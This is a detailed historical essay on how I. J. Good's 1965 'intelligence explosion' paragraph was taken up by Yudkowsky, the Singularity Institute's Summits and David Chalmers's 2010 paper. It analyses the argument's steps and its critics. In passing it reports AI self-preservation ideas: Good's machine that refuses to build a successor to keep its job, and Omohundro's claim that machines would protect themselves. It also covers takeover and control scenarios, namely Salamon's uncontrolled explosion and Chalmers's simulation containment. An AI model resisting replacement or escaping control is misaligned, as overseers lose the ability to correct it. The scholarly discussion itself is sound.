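# How David Chalmers and the Singularity Institute Made I. J. Good's Intelligence Explosion Argument a Standard Text, 2008 to 2013

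## What I. J. Good wrote, and who took it up

An intelligence explosion is a rapid run of ever more intelligent machines, in which each machine designs or improves the next. Whether one could happen is among the older questions about artificial intelligence. If it could, machines might go from roughly as clever as people to far cleverer in a short time, leaving people little chance to correct whatever had gone wrong with the early ones. Many writers call the same event "the singularity", though that word has several other senses. Discussions of the subject usually start with a paragraph that I. J. Good published in 1965. For decades few people quoted it. It became a standard text between about 2008 and 2013, when David Chalmers and the Singularity Institute quoted it, gave its argument names and reworded it.

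Good (1916–2009) was a British mathematician who worked on German naval codes under Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. According to Zabell's *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (2023), he took from Turing the Bayesian approach to statistics, in which a probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a belief. Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, opened *The Singularity* (2010) with Good's paragraph. The Singularity Institute was an American research and advocacy group where the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky worked. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

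### The passage in seven steps

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only three sentences for the argument. They open the article's second section, and they come apart into seven steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. The design of machines is "one of these intellectual activities".
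3. So an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines".
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".
5. Human intelligence "would be left far behind".
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus "the last invention that man need ever make".
7. Step 6 holds only if this first machine proves "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". (This is the control condition.)

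In a Gizmodo extract from his book on the dangers of AI, James Barrat calls this argument a "simple and elegant proof". Its first three steps come close to a proof. If designing machines takes intellect, then a machine that by definition beats everyone at everything intellectual also beats everyone at designing machines.

Step 4 requires more than one act of design, which yields only one better machine. For an explosion, that machine has to design a better one still, and so on, with the gains staying large and the intervals staying short. Good offers no premise about the size of the gains or the length of the intervals, and says only that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He also moves from "could" in step 3 to "would" in step 4, though a machine able to design a successor might never do it. He answers this second difficulty in his next paragraph. He recalls a science-fiction story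 in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job, and replies that such a machine could still improve itself, bit by bit, "by acquiring new equipment".

The definition in step 1 also excludes a machine that merely equals a clever person, so someone who expects only human-level machines has no reason yet to expect an intelligence explosion. Good answered a version of this objection from the British scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television in August 1962 that nobody need build a machine with a man's intelligence, because people already have an easier way of making human brains. Good thought this showed that "highly intelligent people can overlook" the explosion. He considered it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He gives no calculation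 for the doubling, so his step from human-level to ultraintelligent machines rests on a guess.

### The rest of the 1965 article

Good placed the passage in an article that begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He never argued for this directly, and late in life he came to doubt it. The nearest he came to defending it was a half-joking attempt to price the machine. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. An ultraintelligent machine must by definition be worth far more, so Good suggested a "megakeynes", a million times as much, because the machine would give humanity "a good chance of surviving indefinitely". He added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant and the value might therefore be negative. He doubted that anyone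 would spend more than a thousandth of a Keynes to build it.

Right after stating the control condition, Good finds it curious that people so seldom make "this point" "outside of science fiction". He may have meant the whole argument or only the need for a docile machine. Either way, he wanted readers to treat the matter as practical, and a page later he calls his remarks "very real and urgent". In his conclusions, he judges it "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He repeats that it will be the last invention people need make, because it will lead to an intelligence explosion, but this time he leaves out the control condition.

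All this fills perhaps five pages of an article that runs from page 31 to page 88. Most of the rest is a theory of the brain, which Good thought engineers would need to build the machine. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a concept corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that fire together. Good divides each assembly into subassemblies, which different assemblies share and which keep firing for some seconds after the assembly stops. Subassemblies still active from recent thoughts help determine which assembly fires next.

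From this Good gets an account of meaning, in which a statement's meaning to a hearer is the change it makes in what the hearer is likely to think next. His formula covers each assembly that might fire next. It divides the probability that the assembly fires if the hearer has just learned that the statement is true by the probability that it fires if the hearer has just learned that the statement is false, and takes the logarithm. The full set of these numbers, one for each assembly, is a first approximation to the statement's meaning, and the meaning of its negation is the same set with the signs reversed.

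Good treats memory similarly. He argues that trying to recall a name is like searching a library by index terms, with each clue raising or lowering the probability of each stored item. This is difficult because the searcher must estimate probabilities for combinations of clues that have never turned up before. Good had worked for years on a closely related problem, how to estimate frequencies from small samples, and parts of the article read like a statistician applying his specialty to a new field.

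Good also explains why a brain or a machine would store meanings. Suppose a hundred different sentences can express each proposition. If the brain stored the sentences separately, linking two propositions would take 100 × 100 = 10,000 links between sentences. Storing each meaning once would reduce that to one link.

Good imagined the machine as a very large artificial neural network, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters for connections, that learns through reward and punishment much as a child does. He guessed that most of the difficulty would lie in reaching the intelligence of an ape. None of the seven steps depends on these ideas, so a reader can reject subassemblies and still accept the intelligence explosion. This made the paragraph easy to quote without the rest of the article.

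### Earlier versions, 1951 to 1962

In the passage, Good cites three sources for the intelligence explosion, all his own. The earliest, Good (1951), is a review in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* of Douglas Hartree's introduction to calculating machines. Good writes that a nearly human "or perhaps superhuman" machine "could become a modern oracle", and that machines would probably match people once a machine "could do its own programming". He does not yet describe an explosion, and he stops speculating because it would not suit the matter-of-fact book under review.

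Good describes the explosion in a lecture he gave at IBM's research laboratory in December 1958, which IBM printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959). Most of the lecture examines the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early learning machine modeled on neurons, and Good is fairly rude about the mathematics. Near the end, he argues that once somebody has designed a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, it can start designing a better one, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He expects people to hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The result may be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handle it, and he says the important thing is to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

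Good's 1959 passage is blunter about the danger than anything in the 1965 one. In 1959 he made safety depend on people giving the machines the right aim. By 1965 he was relying on the machine to be docile enough to explain how to control it, and he left open where that docility would come from.

The lecture also contains an argument about speed that Good did not carry over. He thought that no artificial brain would be much use until it came near a "critical size", so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He therefore welcomed work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, since it would lengthen the transition and let people adapt. He estimated that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years to build, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if it was built within the next century at all.

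The third source is Good's 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in an anthology he edited of what he called partly-baked ideas. Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, describes these as pet ideas of well-known researchers on the border of current science. The essay describes a route to the explosion that the later passage leaves out. Engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, they can probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. They educate it, teach it how it is made and ask it for "a far more economical and larger machine". At that stage, Good writes, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". A note defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

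The confident adverb of step 4 had already appeared in 1962, but there it applied to an explosion of science rather than of intelligence. The phrase "intelligence explosion" occurs in none of the three texts that Good cites for it in 1965. The difference matters for the argument because one could expect machines to speed up medicine and physics enormously without expecting each machine to produce a cleverer one, and only the second expectation implies that human intelligence would be left far behind.

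The 1962 essay also describes the reluctant machine, but without a story. A selfish machine "might not wish to replace itself" with a much better one, so people could let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. This is an early appearance of self-improvement as distinct from designing a successor, and Good treats it as a way around the machine's reluctance. He also says that machine intelligence may have a ceiling, in which case the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women. In a note, he raises the possibility that a brain above a certain size would run into "insuperable problems of organisation". He still rates it "odds on" that no ceiling exists. The 1965 passage mentions neither the ceiling nor the odds.

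Other parts of the essay are dated. Good wanted the world to end up with a single machine, controlled by the United Nations. He imagined that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would communicate by satellite and decide to merge. He guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978.

### Two dates and a quiet reception

Good's article appeared in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, a series of long survey articles, and citations date it to either 1965 or 1966. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists the volume as *Advances in Computers, Volume 6* (1965), and the three-page reprint of the article that Virginia Tech, Good's last university, issued in 2005 carries the line "©1965". The website Gwern.net files its scan of the original pages under 1966. The publisher probably copyrighted the volume late in 1965 and distributed it in 1966. Good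 had written the article earlier. He gave talks on the material in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964.

At least one specialist reader had the work before it was published. The bookseller Ptak (2011) reproduces the bibliography of a report from about 1964 by the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service. It lists a paper by Good dated May 1963, probably a version of the first draft. Good was then a consultant at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which may be how the agency got the paper. The listed title begins with "The Subassembly Theory of Memory and Meaning" and ends with the ultraintelligent machine. Good had removed the theory from the title by the time the article was published.

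The general public was unlikely to come across an argument about the future of humanity in the published volume. Its other articles, listed in dblp, deal with information retrieval, digital training devices, number systems, space probes and the processing of data from particle detectors. Chalmers remarks in his 2010 paper that Good's article went largely unappreciated at the time, and that later discussion of the singularity took place mostly outside universities. He says this in passing and gives no citation counts, but the exceptions were scattered. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, for example, quoted the passage in 1993 in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

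## The Singularity Institute's essays and Summit talks, 2007 to 2012

By 2007 people used "the singularity" to mean several different things, which annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the ideas into three schools of thought. For each school he gave a core claim, a bolder "strong claim" and a short list of advocates, and he listed Good as an advocate of one of them.

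Accelerating change, the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself and so keeps speeding up. Its bolder members add that this change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which they use to predict when a given technology will arrive. The event horizon, Vernor Vinge's school, holds that minds better than human ones will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because anyone who knew what a superhuman mind would do would have to be at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky called the remaining school the intelligence explosion, using Good's phrase, and listed Good and himself as its two advocates.

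He thought that the core claims supported one another but that the strong claims tended to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099. Vinge's followers would object that nobody can predict that far ahead, and believers in the intelligence explosion would object that progress would by then be far above the old curve. Sorting the claims this way helped Good's argument, because his 1965 passage contains no curves or dates. A reader who distrusted Kurzweil's could reject them and still accept the intelligence explosion.

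### Good's argument without the machine

Yudkowsky's core claim begins, "Intelligence has always been the source of technology." He argues that if technology can produce minds smarter than the smartest people alive, it "closes the loop". His example is the brain-computer interface, a device that connects a brain directly to a computer. People made smarter by these interfaces would probably use their added intelligence to design better ones, which would make them smarter still.

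Yudkowsky's version keeps little of step 1. Good starts from a machine that can "far surpass" everyone at everything intellectual, while Yudkowsky needs only a mind smarter than the smartest person, and that mind can be human. Yudkowsky replaces Good's step 2, the near-truism that designing machines is an intellectual activity, with a generalization about history. It covers all technology and is easier to dispute, since steam engines and vaccines also took money, materials and years of trial and error. Yudkowsky calls it "one good bet" that the enhanced people would design better interfaces, which is franker than Good's shift from "could" to "would". Yudkowsky leaves out the last invention and the control condition, which would not make much sense in an example where humans go on inventing.

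Yudkowsky's strong claim supplies the premises missing from step 4. He writes that the cycle "goes FOOM" like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement "of similar magnitude". In his account, progress runs at the speed of transistors instead of human neurons until it hits physical limits. He states these premises in the essay without arguing for them.

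This gave Good a recognized position, named after his own phrase, alongside the rival positions of Kurzweil and Vinge. It also gave Yudkowsky a respectable predecessor, which was useful when, as he complained in the same essay, some people dismissed the whole subject as "geek religion".

But the list of advocates does not distinguish between the two men's views. A reader could easily conclude that Good had written about brain-computer interfaces or a chain of improvements with a multiplier above one, but neither is in the passage. The closest he came to writing about enhanced people was the specially bred men and women of his 1962 essay.

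In other short texts, Yudkowsky credited Good with another idea Good had not quite written, that of an AI improving itself. In *5-Minute Singularity Intro*, a talk for a small conference, he gives the brain-computer example, says that Good pointed out this feedback cycle in the 1960s, and adds that the "purest case" would be an AI rewriting its own source code. On an undated page of his website, he makes that case the definition, writing that Good coined "intelligence explosion" for the idea that a sufficiently smart AI could "rewrite itself, improve itself". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Institute by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), likewise begins by saying that Good proposed that machines would one day be "smart enough to make themselves smarter".

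For Good, self-improvement was only a way around the reluctant machine. The Institute's writers turned it into the main idea.

The Institute's writers had a reason to prefer the version of the argument in which a machine improves itself. On the same undated page, Yudkowsky argues that a mind able to modify itself precisely will tend to keep the goals it started with. Gandhi, for example, would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows that he would then kill people and he does not want to. If AI systems would reason like this, the goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself may decide the future, so its builders need to get those goals right. This was much of the case for Friendly AI, the Institute's name for AI that stays good for humanity after an intelligence explosion. The argument needs an extra step if each machine builds a separate successor,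 because the designer must also know how to put its own goals into the new machine.

Later summaries of the intelligence explosion school left out Yudkowsky's name. The LessWrong wiki's *Singularity* page credits the intelligence explosion to Good alone, although the site serves the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. The term is Good's, but the page's description of it comes mostly from Yudkowsky: an intelligence "making itself smarter", perhaps a person with a computer-augmented brain or altered genes.

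### The reactor under the squash court

Yudkowsky had already worked out the nuclear comparison at length before he wrote the essay, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). The chapter had circulated for some time before the book came out, in a draft dated 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006).

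Yudkowsky mentions Good twice in the chapter's discussion of how fast machine intelligence might increase. He first cites the 1965 article for "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI gets better at everything, including the task of rewriting itself. After describing the scenario, he notes that Good called it an "intelligence explosion", the only words of Good's that he quotes. By 2006 at the latest, then, Yudkowsky was crediting Good with the idea of a machine that rewrites itself.

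Yudkowsky argues that nothing in history has improved itself in this strong sense. People's discoveries help them make more discoveries, but the human brain is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. Natural selection improves organisms but does little to improve its own workings. An AI that could rewrite its own code from scratch would be changing the system that makes the improvements.

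To answer readers who think AI moves too slowly for an intelligence explosion, he retells how Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. The physicists stacked the pile layer by layer and tracked *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. When *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. The team finished layer 57 on the night of December 1, left the control rods in, and went home. The next afternoon they drew the last rod out in small steps. The radiation rose and leveled off at each step, until they pulled the rod out one more foot and the radiation kept climbing.

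Yudkowsky draws two lessons. The first is that we can infer little about how fast something will work from years of slow research on it, because once the pile existed, events in it happened on the timescale of nuclear interactions. The second is that there is a "huge difference" between an improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that triggers 1.0006.

The arithmetic supports him on whether growth continues, but whether that growth amounts to an explosion also depends on how long each round of improvements takes. If each improvement triggers 0.9994 others of the same size, the total, counting the first, is 1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² + …, or 1/(1 − 0.9994), and the process stops after about 1,667 improvements. At 1.0006 the sum has no limit, but the number of improvements in each round takes about 1,155 rounds to double. In a reactor a round lasts a small fraction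 of a second, so this is still fast. An AI might need a month for each round if it had to run experiments or wait for new chips, and then the doubling would take almost a century.

Fermi could calculate *k* beforehand and check his calculation as his team added layers to the reactor. Yudkowsky has no estimate of the corresponding number for AI and no way to measure it, and he calls the analogy loose. He also doesn't show that the number would stay constant. If the easiest improvements come first, it could start above 1 and fall below it.

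Some of his reasons for expecting a sudden jump do not depend on recursion. Human ancestors went "from caves to skyscrapers" under steady selection, without any sudden increase in brain size. A promising demonstration might attract another $100 million, which could buy a thousand times the computing power, though he doubts that this would produce anything like a thousand times the intelligence. He also thinks people exaggerate the gap between the "village idiot" and Einstein, who are at almost the same point on a scale of all possible minds. An AI that had seemed dumb for years could therefore pass both quickly.

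Good had written that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In the chapter, Yudkowsky mostly writes "might", a weaker claim that is much easier to defend. It is enough for his argument about risk, because a serious possibility of a sudden leap makes it foolish to wait for a warning before working on Friendly AI.

### Hanson's doubts about a small team

Good's passage leaves open whether the explosion would happen inside one laboratory or across a whole economy. In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued about this with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of blog posts that MIRI later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). In the first four posts and the replies printed with them, they argue about a company that Hanson made up, and neither mentions Good.

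Hanson's hypothetical company, UberTool, has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep its improvements to itself, use each version of the tools to build the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries and basically "take over the world". Hanson points out that such cycles of mutual improvement are common and usually run out. By his count, no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

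Hanson then gives the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team devoted to doing so, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thinks that if anyone was going to set off a runaway cycle with a small team, it was Engelbart. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson does not think a few missing ideas were to blame. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of people who make and use them.

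That point bears on Good's definition, which compares an ultraintelligent machine with "any man however clever", one person at a time. If designing good machines takes a community, a machine could be better at it than each member and still be worse than the community as a whole. Hanson pictured growth coming from the whole economy, as firms picked up one another's improvements. He thought the gains from farming and industry had been much less lopsided than those from the earliest innovations in the history of life, mainly because information had become "much leakier", and he took this as a good sign for the future.

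Yudkowsky answered with what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work or changes its own structure. He thought that this and the way early wins make later wins easier explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Better tools did not change the brains of Engelbart's team, while an AI could improve the parts of itself that did the designing. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

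The two men disagreed about how fast an AI's improvements would help it improve further and how fast they would leak to everyone else, neither of which anyone had measured.

### Good at the Singularity Summits

The Institute also ran public conferences, the Singularity Summits, and held the second in San Francisco on September 8 and 9, 2007. Tyler Emerson (2007), its executive director, sent out a news release, *The Singularity Summit 2007*, in which he listed 17 speakers and asked how far off self-improving AI was. He did not mention Good. Luttrell (2007) copied lines from the organizers' website into a blog post, *Singularity Summit 2007*. In those lines the organizers wrote of science moving humanity "beyond its boundary of intelligence" and did not mention Good either. Luttrell added in his own words that each generation of AI would help to build the next until AI needed no human help,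 which is close to Good's argument, but he did not name Good.

The passage reached a large audience that weekend through the technology news site Slashdot, where a reader announced the conference by quoting nearly all of it (runamock, 2007, *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit*). The quotation ends at "last invention that man need ever make", replacing Good's comma with a full stop and omitting his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

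Slashdot readers found the weak points within minutes. One remarked that building a smarter machine would be a "somewhat limiting career move" for the first machine, which is the joke in Good's science-fiction story. Another objected that people would still have to invent a way to stop the machines from destroying them. Good had also addressed this objection, in the clause that runamock left out.

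An anonymous reader raised a better objection, which Good's article does not answer. The intelligence of the best machine a designer can build might rise more slowly than the designer's own intelligence. Suppose a designer of intelligence *x* can build at best a machine of intelligence 50 + *x*/2. A designer at 60 builds a machine at 80, which builds one at 90, which builds one at 95, and so on toward 100. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, as Good said, but none reaches 100. Each gain is half the one before, so the multiplier in Yudkowsky's chain reaction is one half.

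Yudkowsky spoke about Good at the conference, about three weeks before the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted his essay on the schools. According to Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for the magazine *Reason*, Yudkowsky presented the three schools to an audience of about 600 and identified Good as the "modern initiator" of the intelligence explosion. Bailey says Good thought that technology comes from intelligence, and that intelligence applied to itself makes a feedback loop. This is Yudkowsky's core claim, which Bailey attributes to Good. Bailey quotes nothing from the passage, and he starts his account of the talk with Vinge, so the talk probably did not open with Good.

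Bailey's report doesn't mention Good anywhere else, although other speakers discussed self-improving machines. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that such machines would seek resources and protect themselves. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress was accelerating and pointed to a century of steady growth in the world economy. Kurzweil replied that he was mainly talking about information technology. Norvig's point counts against accelerating change but not against an intelligence explosion, so Yudkowsky's distinction between the two was already useful at the Summit.

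At the Singularity Summit 2009 in New York, the Institute's researcher Anna Salamon was scheduled to speak straight after the introduction, and *The New Atlantis* reported that she also gave the last talk. A rough transcript of her opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, begins at the words "1. Good", almost certainly a garbled "I. J. Good". She seems to have been saying that Good coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" for the idea that intelligence is the source of technology, so that "smart leads to smarter to smarter", which is also the core claim of Yudkowsky's essay. In the transcript she does not quote Good's passage or mention him again, and Wood (2009), a blogger's summary from the same day with the same title, does not mention him.

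The Summit thus opened with Good's phrase and a paraphrase of his idea, but not his paragraph. Salamon then argued that a machine able to design a better one would usually do so, whatever its goals, which bears directly on the gaps in Good's argument. A child who might become a chemist or a doctor benefits from getting an education and making friends, because these help with almost any goal. Past a certain level of ability, she said, the best general-purpose step is to build a more intelligent system that shares your goals. Her argument also covers Good's reluctant machine, provided that the machine knows how to pass on its goals.

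Salamon also gave reasons to expect the process to be quick, one of which can serve as a reply to Hanson. The first digital intelligence would be hard to make, but it could then be copied like other software. If it could run on an ordinary computer, there could soon be billions of copies, and some of them could do AI research. The machine could thus supply its own community of tool builders. However, she acknowledged that the first one might cost a million dollars a day to run.

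Half of her talk was about control. She argued that an uncontrolled explosion would kill everyone, because an AI would rearrange matter to suit its goals and people would not survive most rearrangements. A controlled explosion could save us, she said, but the control had to be in place before it began. She compared waiting longer to trying to control an atomic bomb as it goes off. Good had proposed asking the machine how to control it, but she thought that would be too late unless the designers had already given it the right goals.

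David Chalmers spoke at the same conference. Speakers at the Summits of 2008, 2010, 2011 and 2012 may have put Good's paragraph on a slide, but the talks of 2007 and 2009 are not evidence of whether they did.

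## Chalmers's 2009 talk and the opening of his 2010 paper

Chalmers had been thinking about machines that design better machines for well over a decade before the Institute invited him to New York. In a later reply to commentators on his paper, he traces his interest to the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. He felt he had thought of the idea himself, though he supposes other people influenced him, and he had certainly come across it in roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. In 1996 he argued for it on Australian television in a discussion with the AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Douglas Lenat. He first saw the word "singularity" a year later, on Yudkowsky's website.

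Chalmers does not mention Good in this history, so he seems to have reached the idea of an intelligence explosion without Good's passage. His paper cites Vinge's 1993 article, which quotes the passage, and Yudkowsky's essay on the three schools, which names Good. He could have learned of Good from either.

### The talk in New York

In a footnote to the paper, Chalmers says that the invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit "spurred" him to think further about the subject. *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), published by KurzweilAI, gave him equal billing with Kurzweil. *Singularity Summit 2009 (quick post)* (2009), a notice on LessWrong, recommended him to readers and said the organizers were "really trying to raise the intellectual level this year".

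Chalmers spoke on October 3, the first day, under the title "Simulation and the Singularity". The best evidence that he discussed Good is a post from the next morning, *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood, 2009). Wood wrote that Chalmers began by analyzing the core argument "as originally expressed in 1965" by Good, and quoted steps 1 to 6 of the passage. Wood's earlier summary of Salamon's talk had not mentioned Good.

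Wood had no access to the slides when he wrote, so he may have copied the quotation from elsewhere. But the paragraph was probably on a slide, because Chalmers called his paper "a written version of the talk" in a blog post announcing it, which another blogger reproduced in *David Chalmers* (2010), and the paper quotes the same six steps and stops at the same word. The quotation did not impress everyone equally, since the live blog for *The New Atlantis* covers the talk at some length but doesn't mention Good.

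Chalmers then asked how a machine could build something more intelligent than itself. Wood noted his verdict on each of four methods. Direct programming was "really hard" and machine learning "still hard". Brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software, was "not extendible", because a faithful copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the brain. Simulated evolution, in which programs compete and reproduce inside a virtual world, was "where my money is".

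He also thought that simulation would make the process safer. In what he called a "leakproof singularity", people would go slowly, creating the machines inside a simulated world and giving them no information about ours, so that they wouldn't know anyone was controlling them. According to *The New Atlantis*, he doubted that designers could build reliable limits into the machines beforehand, because their behaviour would be too hard to predict. He preferred to watch each new intelligence and terminate the undesirable ones. Good, by contrast, had expected to learn from the machine how to control it.

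One listener, in a blog post titled *David Chalmers* (2009), found the formal argument plausible except for the assumption that some technique could produce a machine more intelligent than people. "Maybe human-level intelligence is all that's possible," the listener wrote. That doubt also applies to Good's passage, since Good defines the ultraintelligent machine without showing that one can exist.

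### From the talk to the paper

Chalmers gave versions of the talk at West Point, the City University of New York and several other places over the following months. Brown, in *The Singularity and Simulation*, describes the New York lecture and a puzzle he put to Chalmers there. If we live in a simulation, we are somebody's AI, and by Chalmers's argument AI should lead to something more intelligent within years. That hasn't happened, so perhaps we are not in a simulation. Chalmers answered that those years would pass in the simulators' world, where our whole history might take seconds.

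Brown also recalls that Chalmers was cautious about dates and suggested that human-level AI might arrive within 3,000 years. In the paper, Chalmers says "within centuries".

Chalmers announced the paper about two weeks before speaking at a consciousness conference in Tucson, calling himself "still an amateur on these topics" and asking for comments. The conference ran from April 12 to 17, according to its program, the Center for Consciousness Studies' *Toward a Science of Consciousness* (2010), so he probably posted the paper around the end of March. By April 8 a blogger had copied out the opening of the draft, including Good's paragraph.

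Two of the six people Chalmers thanks for comments on the paper had links to the Institute. Michael Vassar was its president, as shown by its press release for the Summit, which lists him as the contact (Singularity Institute 2009), and Carl Shulman was one of its researchers. The others include Hofstadter and the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who later attacked the argument. The Institute therefore provided the occasion and some of the criticism, but the paragraph and Chalmers's explanation of it were already in the draft he posted in spring 2010, and the journal published them almost unchanged.

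Chalmers lectured on the paper at Oxford on May 10, 2010, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published it later that year, at 59 pages. In the abstract, Chalmers equates the singularity with "I.J. Good's 'intelligence explosion'" and defines both as the rapid transition from greater-than-human AI to superintelligence. This definition differs from Good's, which starts nearer the end of that transition, with a machine that already far surpasses everybody.

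### What Chalmers added to the paragraph

On the first page of his 2010 paper, Chalmers asks what happens when machines become more intelligent than humans. He says one view is that an explosion to ever-greater levels of intelligence will follow. He credits Good with "the basic argument", though he does not claim Good had the idea first. In a footnote, he points to John Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution", in which people under attack from aliens build machines that design ever smarter machines.

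He then quotes the passage without its control condition and explains its "key idea" in five sentences. His explanation is more careful than the original. Good says only that an ultraintelligent machine could design "even better machines", and leaves the reader to guess what they would be better than. They might merely be better than the machines people design, which would not start an explosion. Chalmers closes this gap as follows:

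1. A machine more intelligent than humans is better than humans at designing machines.
2. So it can design a machine more intelligent than the best that humans can design.
3. Humans designed the first machine, so it is at most as intelligent as the best that humans can design.
4. So the first machine can design one more intelligent than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to each one after it.

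He leaves step 3 implicit in the words "if it is itself designed by humans". The argument relies on comparing the machine with its human designers, so it is enough to show that the machine can outdo them, without showing directly that it can outdo itself.

Chalmers also assumes less about the first machine than Good did. It only has to be more intelligent than humans, while Good's has to "far surpass" all of them in every intellectual activity. This makes the argument easier to start, but Chalmers then has to assume that a more intelligent machine is better at designing machines, since a machine could be more intelligent than us overall and still be mediocre at engineering. Good didn't need this assumption because his definition already covered machine design.

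Chalmers is more cautious than Good, who was sure of an explosion. Chalmers expects only a sequence of machines, each more intelligent than the last, and only "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of". This condition allows for Good's reluctant machine.

But a sequence of this kind need not be an explosion. The Slashdot reader's machines also form such a sequence, and they never reach 100. At this point in the paper, Chalmers has not yet said how large each step would be, so the weakness in Good's step 4 remains.

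His explanation also fits badly with simulated evolution, the method he had favored in New York. If people breed a machine in a virtual world, it is not clear that they have designed it, and it may be more intelligent than anything they could design. The machine could then be a better designer than people and still be unable to design its own equal. Chalmers could reply that breeding is a way of making machines, and that a more intelligent breeder would do it better. That may be true, but success at breeding might depend more on computing time than on the breeder's intelligence. When he states the idea in his own words, in the opening lines of the paper and in his reply to commentators, he says that each generation "creates" the next, which covers breeding as well as design.

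### Fixing the word "singularity"

After explaining Good's argument, Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from the "speed explosion". The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the argument for a speed explosion in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers. Once the designers are computers, each doubling halves the time needed for the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole series (2 + 1 + ½ + …) adds up to four years.

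Chalmers combines the speed explosion with the intelligence explosion. He supposes that in two years of its own working time a machine can produce another that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that each new machine can do the same, forever. Then infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence pass every finite level.

Speed grows much faster than intelligence, though. Ten generations would take about a day and a half less than four years. By then the machines would be about a thousand times as fast as the first but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. Almost all the dramatic gains in intelligence come in the last moments, when the assumption of endless doubling is least believable. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the process before it reached infinity, but he sees no reason to think human brains are anywhere near the physical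 limits.

Chalmers insists that the two explosions are logically independent. This matters for reading Good, whose passage does not imply that each round of design would take less time than the one before. Readers who think Good predicted an accelerating series of machines are attributing to him an idea from Solomonoff or Yudkowsky. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky had by then given up the argument from hardware trends.

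This prepares for his account of the word. He gives Vinge the credit for introducing "singularity" in an opinion article of 1983 (the draft had said 1993) and distinguishes three senses:

- In a loose sense, it covers ever faster technological change that leads to unpredictable consequences.
- In a very strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite.
- In a moderate sense, which is "perhaps the core sense", it is an intelligence explosion "through the recursive mechanism set out by I. J. Good", with or without a speed explosion or infinity.

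Chalmers says he will always use "singularity" in the core sense. In a footnote he recommends Yudkowsky's 2007 essay for its "useful taxonomy". Yudkowsky had listed himself beside Good as an advocate of the intelligence explosion school, but Chalmers names only Good.

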